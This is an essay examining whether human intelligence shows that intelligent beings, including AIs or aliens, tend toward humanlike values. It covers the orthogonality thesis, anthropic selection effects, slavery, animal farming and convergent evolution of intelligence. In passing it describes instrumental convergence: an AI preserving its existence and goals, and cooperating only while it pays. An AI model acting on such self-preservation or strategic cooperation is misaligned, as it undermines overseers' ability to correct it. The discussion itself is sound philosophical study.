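# What human intelligence shows about the values of intelligent beings: the anthropic and exceptionalism arguments

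## The argument from the human case and the ideas it uses

The argument from the human case is an inference from one species to intelligent beings in general. Humans are the most intelligent beings known, and most humans care about fairness, knowledge and at least some of the people around them. Some people conclude that intelligence tends to bring such values with it, so a very intelligent alien or machine would probably be decent too.

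Anthropic reasoning is the study of evidence that people can have only because somebody exists to have it. Humans use evidence of this kind when they consider how intelligent beings turn out. Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ from other beings in kind, or hold a privileged rank among minds. It can support or block the inference from humans to other intelligent beings, depending on what the privilege is.

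Few people write the argument out. Most who rely on it simply expect its conclusion to hold. In the case of artificial intelligence, the expectation is that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". The Oxford philosopher Stuart Armstrong wrote an early draft of *General purpose intelligence* against this view, and said the paper would succeed if it forced people who hold the view to give positive arguments for it. A full version of the argument needs at least four premises and two conclusions, and each is open to an objection.

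1. Humans are the most intelligent beings known. This depends on what "intelligent" means, and AI systems already outdo people at many tasks that once seemed to require intelligence.
2. Humans have humanlike values. If "humanlike" covers whatever humans happen to want, the premise is empty, and if it means something like kindness and fairness, a good deal of human history counts against it.
3. Humans are a fair sample of intelligent beings. One species is a very small sample, and it is also the species doing the sampling.
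4. Their intelligence helps to explain their values. The two might merely have turned up together, as when the tallest man in a village is also its only beekeeper, or both might come from something else, such as life in groups.
5. So intelligence tends to produce humanlike values. Even if all four premises are true, intelligence might have this effect only in company with other things that humans have, such as long childhoods.
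6. This holds for minds of other origins. Whatever human ancestry contributed could be missing from a mind with a different ancestry, or with none.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The blog post *The Link Between Intelligence and a Moral Sense* (2022) quotes one defence of it, that moral judgement emerges from human rationality because a highly intelligent being can foresee what its actions will do to others and can therefore judge them good or evil. But a poisoner needs the same foresight, so this defence explains how a being becomes able to make moral judgements without explaining why it would care about them. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* treats human compassion, cooperation in very large groups and unusually high intelligence as connected puzzles, because at first sight natural selection would not lead us to expect any of them. They may well be connected,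 but cooperation could have led to intelligence rather than the reverse, which would give the argument little support.

### Three conclusions from one fact

People draw three conclusions from the existence of humans: that intelligence can arise, that it arises often, and that it brings certain values. Our existence proves the first, but it is a much poorer guide to how often intelligence arises. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, points out that anyone who asks this question lives on a planet where intelligent life evolved, or traces their origin to one, however rare such planets are. Whether intelligence brings certain values is a separate question.

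Suppose that intelligent beings who make tools and study the stars have evolved on a hundred planets in a galaxy. On one planet they descend from apes that lived in groups and raised their young together, and they care about one another. On the other ninety-nine they descend from solitary hunters, trade when it benefits them, and feel nothing for anybody. Intelligence in this galaxy has no tendency to bring concern for others. Yet the beings descended from apes, who know of no one else, could still argue from their own case that it does, and nothing they had observed would contradict them.

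Conversely, even if only one planet in a galaxy ever produces intelligence, it could still be true that any species that became intelligent would become kind. So evidence about how easily intelligence evolves is not enough to determine what intelligent beings want.

### Intelligence, goals and the orthogonality thesis

The usual reply to the argument comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper about the motives of possible AI systems. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, whatever those ends are. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. If a mother takes a second job to pay for her son's medicine, the wages are an instrumental goal and his health is presumably a final one.

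Agents with very different final goals often need the same means. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and his examples include staying in existence and keeping one's goals unchanged, both of which help an agent achieve almost any goal. Cooperation may be another such means. If so, an intelligent being's cooperation is weak evidence that it cares about its partners, since it might stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its goals.

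Some researchers doubt that intelligence can be defined in a value-free way. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call it a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. On this view, calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it. If that approval extends to people's aims, premise 4 of the argument from the human case becomes partly true by definition. Someone who starts from this sense of "intelligent" and ends with a prediction about skilful planners has switched between two meanings of the word. Bostrom's narrower sense avoids this switch. He illustrates it with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that such a man may be irrational, but says he could still be a superb planner.

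With the terms fixed in this way, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An agent of enormous intelligence could want nothing except to count the grains of sand on a beach. The hedge "more or less" covers some awkward cases: a very simple mind may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Part of the support comes from David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire, so that learning more facts would not by itself supply new aims. Bostrom thinks the thesis can survive without Hume, for instance if an agent's standing desires are strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommend. (Whether better reasoning would lead every agent to the same moral truths is a question for a later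 section.)

Bostrom also warns that human variety is a poor guide to how far minds can differ, which bears on premise 3. His example is the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. They seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, and their minds are close together in the space of all possible minds.

The longest defence of the thesis is Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, the published version of the draft. It opens by conceding that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, like the wish to be much less efficient. Others are too unwieldy, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Armstrong sets both sorts aside, and he does not try to show that one agent's intelligence and goals could vary freely over time. He defends a claim about existence: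 "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". For agents that people could actually build, he makes an even weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what their final goals could be.

The defence begins with AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that pursues whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent of that kind whose task is to design a second, physically possible agent with the same goal. Anyone who thinks that some goal G could never belong to an efficient agent in the real world must accept a position Armstrong finds extraordinary: that this designer would fail, that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent, and that a determined human society could not build one even if it had a million years.

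For minds at the human level, he points to the range of actual people, who include saints, serial killers and crowds that enjoyed public executions. He adds that a person will organise the logistics of a genocide for a salary. A designer could build both the employee and the employer into one machine, whose goal would then be whatever the employer rewarded.

Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis might fail for minds beyond the human level. Incompleteness is the view that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. Convergence is the stronger view that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. He thinks Convergence is very unlikely, because it would have to happen even if the designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. He admits that his case against Incompleteness is weaker.

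### Possible and likely

Even if Armstrong is right about all of this, he hasn't refuted the argument from the human case, because its conclusion is about a tendency. Height predicts weight even though a person can be two metres tall and weigh fifty kilograms. Similarly, a brilliant being with no interest in anyone else could be possible but rare. Bostrom notes in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice.

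The thesis conflicts with views on which intelligence guarantees morality. One such view, which Armstrong mentions and which András Kornai took from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, is that every agent, simply by being an agent, must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. A single possible counterexample would refute that view, but not the weaker claim that intelligent agents are usually moral.

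*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that readers keep confusing the two, partly because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll for the essay, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and final goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Polls this small cannot show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that the wording matters a lot. The essay also criticizes Armstrong for arguing only against a very strong form of convergence. This criticism seems fair, because most superintelligences could have similar goals even if it were possible for a superintelligence to have any goal.

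One explanation the essay suggests is that a mind may be unable to model social life well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. If so, premise 4 would be true for a reason that also applied to aliens and machines. The essay offers this as a conceivable scenario and does not claim to have evidence for it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, goes further and defends the tendency. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 could care mostly about heroin, but he thinks that separating intelligence from decent goals that far normally takes some effort. He offers "the Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in place of orthogonality. He argues from history that education has improved people's goals as well as their power to reach them, and that it helped to bring about the abolition of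 slavery and the emancipation of women. He also argues that the more moral side won the Second World War partly because it attracted the more thoughtful scientists. Armstrong's paper lists counterexamples, including Newton as vindictive and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme, as evil. Aaronson and Armstrong are both choosing their examples. Even if Aaronson's history is right, it concerns people, who start out with some capacity for empathy that schooling can widen, so it supports step 5 among humans but provides very little evidence about step 6.

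Bostrom himself expects some regularities among evolved minds. He would not be surprised if an intelligent alien had motives to do with food, injury or offspring, and a member of a social species might also be loyal to its group and resent free-riders. But he attributes these motives to evolution and social life rather than intelligence. This is a problem for premise 4 because evolution, social life and intelligence came together in humans. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* observes that minds with another origin might have other motives, but also that perhaps only that shared origin, or a close copy of it, can produce minds like these at all.

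An agent's surroundings may shape its goals as much as its origin does. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The weak version holds that nearly any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment. They reject the strong version, which holds that nearly any combination is possible in every environment. An agent among powerful rivals might rewrite its own goals so that others could trust its promises, and under fierce competition many agents might end up with nearly the same goals. These shared goals would be whatever helps an agent survive among its peers, which need not include kindness to the weak.

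### Observers as a sample

Premise 3, that humans are a fair sample, raises a different problem, which is selection effects. A selection effect occurs when a method of collecting data can pick up only part of the population. The primer's example is a net that brings up a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, from a pond whose smaller fish slip through the mesh. In an observation selection effect, the data are limited to cases where someone exists to observe them. For example, everyone at a school reunion has survived the years since graduation, but nobody should infer from this that the class has been lucky.

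To correct for the filter, one has to choose a reference class, the set of observers among whom one treats oneself as a random pick. This choice affects whether one looks typical. A nurse who wonders whether her pay is typical will get different answers depending on whether she compares herself with nurses in her city or with all the workers in the world. Humans may likewise look typical among beings that can reason about probability and very odd among all creatures that can see.

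The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is a rule for using such a class. Under Bostrom's definition, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Anthropic Bias*, people should reason as though they had been drawn at random from all the observers in their class. The class here contains only observers who actually exist in the past, present or future. Anders Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* mentions Bostrom's everyday example of the driver who feels that the next lane is always faster. Cars bunch up in slow lanes, so at any given moment more drivers are in them, and a driver who reasons as though she had been picked at random from all the drivers on the road should expect to be in a slow lane.

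The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in one's position exist. If a concert hall mails free tickets to randomly chosen townspeople and you receive one, the ticket is evidence that the hall gave away a thousand rather than ten, because a larger giveaway was more likely to reach you. Under SIA, existing is evidence in the same way. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) instead takes one's existence for granted, as if one were certain to get a ticket and could learn about the hall only from one's seat.

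Sandberg uses a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty to show how the two rules can give different answers. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she first wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Followers of SSA answer one half, because there is one observer either way. Followers of SIA answer one third, because tails produces more wakings that could be her current one. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and each rule has consequences in other cases that many of them find hard to accept.

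Under either rule, a being has to be intelligent enough to ask the question to count itself among those who ask it, but it does not obviously have to be kind. The solitary hunters in the invented galaxy feel nothing for one another, yet they would build telescopes and discover, as surely as humans have, that intelligence evolved on their planet.

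## What counts as humanlike values

Premise 2 of the argument from the human case is that humans have humanlike values. If "humanlike" means "as humans are", the premise is true by definition. If every human enjoyed torturing children, for instance, then enjoying it would be humanlike. Because the premise would be true whatever humans were like, it contains no information about them and cannot help to show what values intelligence leads to. Any species could make the same claim about itself. Intelligent spiders that ate their mates, for example, could correctly say that the most intelligent beings they knew of all had spiderlike values.

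The remedy is to describe a trait without mentioning humans, for example "gives some weight to the welfare of strangers". An observer could look for this trait in any species and might not find it. The solitary hunters in the invented galaxy lack it, although they are intelligent. Premise 2 then becomes the factual claim that most humans give some weight to the welfare of strangers, which is probably true but could have been false. (Choosing the trait after seeing what humans are like has a statistical cost, which a later section works out.)

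### The broad sense and the narrow sense

In the broad sense, humanlike values are general dispositions that one could describe without mentioning humans, such as some concern for the welfare of others. In the narrow sense, they are the specific mix of concerns that humans have, including a taste for jokes, a wish for privacy and the feeling that the dead deserve a funeral. A creature that fed hungry strangers but saw nothing wrong with reading their letters would have humanlike values only in the broad sense.

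The argument's weak point depends on which sense of "humanlike values" it uses. In the broad sense, intelligence might well help to explain the trait, because beings with quite different histories could share it. But the conclusion is not very reassuring, since a being that gives some weight to the welfare of strangers may give it very little, or may have a peculiar idea of what is good for them. The narrow conclusion would be far more reassuring, since beings with all our concerns would presumably want a world we could enjoy. But Premise 4 is then hard to believe, because skill at reaching goals does not explain why people hold funerals. Evidence for the broad conclusion does not justify the reassurance that the narrow one would give.

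How much this matters depends on what happens when a being shares most but not all human values. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the result could be worthless, a view the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the values that shape the future leave out boredom, and the future is a single excellent experience repeated forever. In another, they leave out contact with reality, and everybody ends up in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. Carlsmith reports the researcher Katja Grace's objection that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different. Each example removes a whole concern, so it does not follow that every small change would be as ruinous.

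The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument is that two sets of values can agree on ordinary choices but disagree when a very powerful agent searches for the best possible outcome according to one of them. This is a reason to worry about a being that could rearrange galaxies, but much less of a reason to worry about a neighbour, who can have slightly odd values and still be a good neighbour.

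### Flight and feathers

The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart drew a similar distinction between universal and parochial features of life in *Evolving the Alien* (2002), a book about what extraterrestrial life might be like. PSFG's *Professor Jack Cohen* (2016), a science fiction group's profile, explains that universal features solve problems likely to come up anywhere, while parochial features belong to one planet or island. Cohen infers that a feature is universal when very different creatures have developed it separately. For example, birds, bats, insects and some fish all took to the air, and both plants and various bacteria photosynthesize.

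His examples of parochial features include the human throat, where the airway crosses the path of food. Hamilton-Paterson, in *Forget the Klingons*, a review of the book, traces this arrangement to a lobe-finned fish that happened to make it ashore. People choke to death because of it, but too rarely for natural selection to have removed it. Universal features are more usually called convergent traits, which separate lineages tend to reach independently, while parochial features are contingent traits, which depend on the accidents of a single history.

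Whether a trait counts as convergent can depend on how finely one describes it. *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, gives feathers as an example of something that evolved only once. So a bird's wing is convergent if one describes it as a means of flight and contingent if one describes it as an arrangement of feathers. Similarly, among values, looking after one's young might turn out to be convergent, whereas crying at weddings is surely contingent. A broadly described trait is more likely to turn up elsewhere, but the description tells us less about the creature that has it.

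Biologists disagree about whether intelligence is universal. Cohen thinks it is, though he is less sure about self-awareness. The post on Coyne's blog groups human mental complexity with feathers and elephants' trunks, as something that happened once. The two claims may be about different things. Cohen and Stewart use the word "extelligence" for knowledge that a culture passes on through language and stores outside any one person's body. Peter Rogerson's *Alien Evolution* (2014), another review of the book, reports that they are willing to believe extelligence is widespread in the universe, but concede that only one of the millions of species on Earth has produced it. By Cohen's own standard, then, neither extelligence nor any value that appears only in humans counts as universal yet.

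### Where the parts of human values come from

Human values in the narrow sense probably have several sources. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide these values into three components: values that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They want an AI system that learns human values by watching people to start from a reasonable first guess.

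The mammalian part is based on the work of Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who identified seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Care is tenderness towards loved ones, especially offspring. The panic or grief system produces the distress of a young animal separated from its mother and drives animals to seek company. According to Panksepp and Biven, these systems depend mainly on brain regions far below the neocortex, the outer layer that is highly developed in humans.

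If this is right, it weakens premise 4. Much of what people find most lovable in human nature is also present in other mammals such as cows, so human intelligence is not needed to explain it. The shared traits also include rage. But care, as Sarma and Hay describe it, is for loved ones, and concern for strangers requires something more. That might come from cognition, if people who can reason notice that a stranger's child suffers just as their own would, or from history, through particular religions, laws and trading habits. The argument from the human case requires it to come mostly from cognition. Sarma and Hay do not try to settle the matter. They call their division informal and offer it as a framework for research. They suggest studying the mammalian part by having software infer goals from videos of people and of other mammals, then comparing the results.

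They also suspect that human values conflict less than they seem to. In their example, one friend wants Indian food because of the spice and the other wants Italian because of the noodles, so Thai food would satisfy both. Perhaps a cleverer mind could find similar solutions to larger quarrels, but it is hard to see what solution would satisfy both a slaveholder and the woman he owns.

### Slavery

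A person can give "some weight to the welfare of strangers" and still own slaves. Slavery was legal in many societies for most of recorded history, and a slaveholder who gave money to beggars and grieved when a neighbour's son drowned would have the trait. A definition that excludes him has to specify which strangers count and how much.

The end of slavery would be better evidence for the argument if intelligence led people to see that slavery was wrong, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that it did. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say it would be ahistorical to deny the role of Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing. They would like to think that people would have come to oppose slavery whatever path their culture took, but they do not think history supports this.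 They add that modern societies are too young to show whether universalism can last once people stop sincerely believing in a religion that teaches it.

Their account is incomplete. Christians kept slaves for many centuries and quoted the Bible in defence of it, so the doctrine was not enough by itself, though it may have been necessary. Aaronson, as the previous section described, gives much of the credit to education. Abolition could easily have needed both, and it is difficult to separate their effects with only one history to study. In either case, the people who kept slaves and the people who freed them had the same kind of brain and nearly the same native intelligence, yet they treated strangers very differently. A defender of the argument can still say that learning made the difference, but then the conclusion is about educated humans rather than intelligence in general.

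### Sadism

A definition of humanlike values has to say that the being wants strangers to do well, and that it wants this as a final goal. If the definition required only that the being is strongly affected by how strangers feel, it would include sadists, who want other people to suffer and enjoy it when they do, and the crowds at public executions whom Armstrong mentions. The goal has to be final because a slave trader also wants his captives to arrive in good health, but only so that he can sell them.

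Cruelty also differs from harm. An interrogator who tortures a prisoner for a name may take no pleasure in it and would stop if the prisoner talked. The suffering is an instrumental goal for him, whereas for a sadist it is a final goal. Most of the harm people do to one another probably requires no sadism, only some other goal and too little concern for the victim. But some humans are sadistic, so sadism belongs to the mixture that the narrow sense refers to, even though nobody who hopes aliens will have humanlike values is hoping for sadism.

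### Farmed animals

Our treatment of pigs is a more direct test, because it shows how the most intelligent species on the planet treats a less intelligent one. People kill 3.8 million pigs a day, or about 1.4 billion a year, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day*. 3tres3's trade report *Global pig meat market developments in 2023* (2024) gives a 2023 total of 124.5 million tonnes of pig meat, using data from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). That is consistent with the number of pigs killed, since it works out to about 90 kilograms per pig, an ordinary carcass weight. Pig meat made up 34 percent of the world's meat by weight in 2022, according to the FAO's *World production of meat, main items* (2024).

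Most land animals slaughtered for meat are chickens, and pigs are a small part of the total. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* reports, again from FAO data, that the total has risen for 60 years and reached 83 billion in 2022. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* puts it at 87.9 billion in 2024, nearly eleven for every person alive. The total grew by 1.85 percent that year, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. The rise per person may have more to do with incomes than with any change in how people feel about animals, but one would not expect it if concern for other creatures grew automatically as people became better educated.

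Few people who buy pork want pigs to suffer, and many of them love their dogs. Sarma and Hay mention that millions of people watch videos of animals making friends. They also imagine a household robot that cooks the family pet because it has correctly worked out that the pet is nutritious. They call the line between animals people love and animals people eat "far from obvious", and add that on a farm one animal may be both. Where people draw that line seems to be a clear example of a contingent trait.

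The argument depends heavily on whether pigs count as "strangers". If they do, most humans give strangers' welfare so little weight that a moderate saving on dinner can outweigh it. If they do not, the trait that the record supports is concern for strangers of one's own kind, which an intelligent alien could fully share while treating humans the way humans treat pigs.

### One set of values or many

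The human record, then, is better described as kindness within limits than as simple kindness, since even slaveholding societies had hospitality and charity. But those limits have differed so much between societies that one might doubt whether "human values" refers to any single thing.

The essay *Humans in Funny Suits* says that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise. It also says that the facial expressions for these emotions are the same everywhere, which psychologists still dispute. The essay argues that a species that reproduces sexually has to be uniform in its complex machinery, because otherwise the parts inherited from two parents would not fit together. But people can share emotions without sharing values. A slave who is angry at his master feels the same emotion as a master who is angry at a runaway, even though they disagree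 about whether the slave should be free.

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect human values to vary widely. Much of what people want is for themselves or their own families. If Bob and Sally each want status for themselves, their values have the same form but conflict. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the endlessly repeated bliss or the illusion machines that Yudkowsky considers worthless, so a strict version of the narrow sense would exclude some actual humans. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care chiefly about preventing suffering. They would agree about most everyday decisions, but if they had unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss while negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

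Some of these differences might disappear if people knew more. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that legislators with very different politics agreed to act on leaded petrol once it was clear that the lead damaged children's brains. But they expect knowledge to settle only some disputes, and Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the hypothesis that most people would converge if they reflected.

So in the narrow sense there are probably many sets of human values, which overlap a great deal in ordinary life. In the broad sense, it is fair to say that most humans care about some others, provided one adds that they differ greatly about which others. To find out whether intelligence has anything to do with this, one needs traits that a species could turn out not to have. Five candidates are:

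- Care for kin: the being accepts costs in order to help its relatives.
- Reciprocity: it returns help to those who have helped it, and withholds help from those who have not. A purely selfish trader could pass this test.
- Concern for strangers: it wants individuals who are neither relatives nor partners to do well, for their own sake, even if they can never repay it. One should also record whether this extends to other species.
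- Curiosity: it takes trouble to learn things it has no foreseeable use for. Any skilful planner will look for useful information, so that does not count.
- Cruelty: it wants others to suffer, as a final goal. This has to be on the list because humans are cruel as well as intelligent. If finding intelligence and kindness together in one species were enough to show that intelligence produces kindness, the same reasoning would show that it produces cruelty.

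## Why every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Humans could have lacked any of these five traits and still drawn up the list, but only an intelligent species could have drawn it up. This makes the evolution of intelligence on Earth unusual evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The people who have relied on this evidence most were trying to predict artificial intelligence.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that engineers should soon be able to match evolution, because it produced several kinds of intelligent animal without foresight. He compared this with flight, which animals mastered long before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in two premises: evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

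Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divide this argument into smaller steps and question the inference that if evolution produced human intelligence, doing so cannot have been very hard for evolution. Engineers' success in building intelligence would not prove this step. In his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that people have achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are hard for evolution.

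The objection is that human-level intelligence may evolve so rarely that it took an enormous number of planets to produce it on a few, including Earth. Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, no such path exists, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops it. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars, so under Hard Intelligence, human-level intelligence would probably not evolve anywhere unless the whole universe were vastly larger than the part we can see.

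Yet in both scenarios, every civilisation that investigates its own origins finds that evolution produced its ancestors, because planets where evolution produced no intelligent life have no observers.

### One planet in ten, or one in a million

Suppose the universe has a billion planets with life, and you think it equally likely that intelligence arises on one in ten of them or on one in a million. The first rate would give 100 million civilisations and the second would give 1,000. Assume that all civilisations have the same number of people.

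The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in your position. That favours the first hypothesis by 100 million to 1,000, or 100,000 to 1. Your probability for the second hypothesis therefore falls from one half to about one in 100,000.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) instead compares the fraction of observers in your reference class who would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet under each hypothesis. If the class contains only beings intelligent enough to ask whether intelligence evolved, all of them would find that it had under either hypothesis, so the odds stay even.

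This result depends on the size of the universe and on the reference class. If there were only ten living planets, the chance that intelligence arose on at least one would be 65 percent on the first hypothesis (1 − 0.9^10) and about one in 100,000 on the second, so the existence of any intelligent beings would strongly favour the first, even under SSA. With a billion planets, intelligence almost certainly arises somewhere on either hypothesis. If the reference class included beetles, a randomly chosen member would be more likely to be intelligent on the first hypothesis, so finding that you are intelligent would favour it.

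For people who accept SIA, the question is nearly settled before they look at any fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival, a follower of SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. SIA favours easier evolution only up to a point, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches ours. If intelligence usually arose very early, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth, and if it were very common, aliens might have settled here first. But SIA also requires anyone who gives some probability to there being infinitely many observers like us to become certain that there are. Many people find that hard to accept, and they have to look for other evidence.

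### Evidence from other branches

Bats find their way by echolocation. Our existence does not depend on bats, so if echolocation almost never evolved, we should have expected to find an Earth without it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone undecided whether echolocation exists on 1 percent of the planets with observers like us or on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

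The same reasoning applies to intelligence below the human level, as long as it evolved outside our ancestry. Any trait that human intelligence requires must have evolved at least once among our ancestors, however improbable it was. But the selection effect does not require the trait to evolve again in another lineage, so if it did, that is good evidence that the trait was not extremely hard to evolve.

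The octopus is the most distant example, since its last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Their relatives the cuttlefish can remember where and in what circumstances they learned what a signal meant, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the perception of time. Cuttlefish do this without a hippocampus, the part of the brain that such memories depend on in mammals.

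Crows and humans last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Another test of intelligence is whether an animal can work out where someone has moved a hidden object. Among primates, only the great apes have passed convincingly, but most of the parrots and crow-like birds tested also pass. *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks* describes the same ability in a bird from a different order.

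Dolphins and whales are also clever. The review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* describes orcas that hunt flexibly and some cetaceans that deliberately deceive members of their group. But these animals inherited a mammal's brain, so they provide less evidence than octopuses do about how easily the early stages of intelligence evolve.

Birds would have the same limitation if they and mammals, including us, had inherited the brain circuits behind their intelligence from a common ancestor. Biologists argued about this for decades. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that circuits in bird brains resembled those in the mammalian neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. The anatomist Luis Puelles later found that the bird structure and the neocortex grow from different regions of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

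Several studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, sensory information passes through three kinds of neuron in turn. The first receives it, the second combines it, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The team injected chick embryos with a chemical that labels newly formed cells to see when each kind of neuron appeared. The chick's neurons formed in a different order from the mouse's and in different parts of the embryo, yet the finished circuits worked in similar ways. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits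 to the wings of birds and bats.

Birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar circuits independently, but partly from inherited cell types and DNA. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, another of the studies, found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron (which quieten other neurons) with mammals and reptiles, but that many of their excitatory neurons have diverged. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a third study, which found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop.

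The animals make it unlikely that there was an extremely hard step between the first nervous systems and the abilities of a crow. Shulman gives three possible explanations: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a very hard step between crows and humans, or the wormlike ancestor may, by extraordinary luck, have had a nervous system that evolution could easily extend.

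The last possibility is hard to rule out, because all the descendants of a shared ancestor can benefit from its luck. Eyes have evolved many times, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. A shared environment raises the same problem. If the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs made room for both clever birds and clever mammals, then crows and humans would both owe their intelligence to one accident.

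Animal intelligence may also differ from ours in ways that stop it from developing into something similar, just as a chess program can beat every human at chess and be useless for anything else. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises comparative psychologists' common assumption that distantly related species have evolved the same general ability to solve problems. If crows and apes have instead evolved separate skills that look alike in tests, they are weaker evidence about general skill at reaching goals.

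Human-level intelligence has no second example on a distant branch of the evolutionary tree. This does not necessarily show that the last step is the hard one, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans have exterminated many species and may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. So even if the last step were easy, most civilisations might find no equals on their planet.

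### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution provides another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken a large fraction of Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. On current estimates, Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. This is a strange coincidence, because the Sun determines how long Earth stays habitable but not how long intelligence takes to evolve. One might have expected the two times to differ by a factor of thousands.

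Carter considered how long evolution would take on average to produce observers if planets stayed habitable forever. If the average were far shorter than Earth's habitable lifetime, say 50 million years, we would probably have evolved when Earth was much younger. If it were far longer, most planets with life would become uninhabitable before observers evolved. Observers on the few exceptions would still find, as we do, that intelligence evolved on their planet, and it would tend to have evolved late. An average close to Earth's habitable lifetime would also fit, but Carter thought such a match too unlikely to take seriously without further evidence. He therefore concluded that the average is far longer and that intelligent life is very rare.

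In his model, the delay comes from a small number of hard steps, which are transitions that intelligence requires but that would each take longer, on average, than the planet's whole habitable lifetime. In an example from the economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only from people who open all five in time. They will have opened the two easy locks in about the usual times but spent roughly equal times on the other three, perhaps 15 or 20 minutes each. If one of those three normally took a million years, the successful attempts would look much the same.

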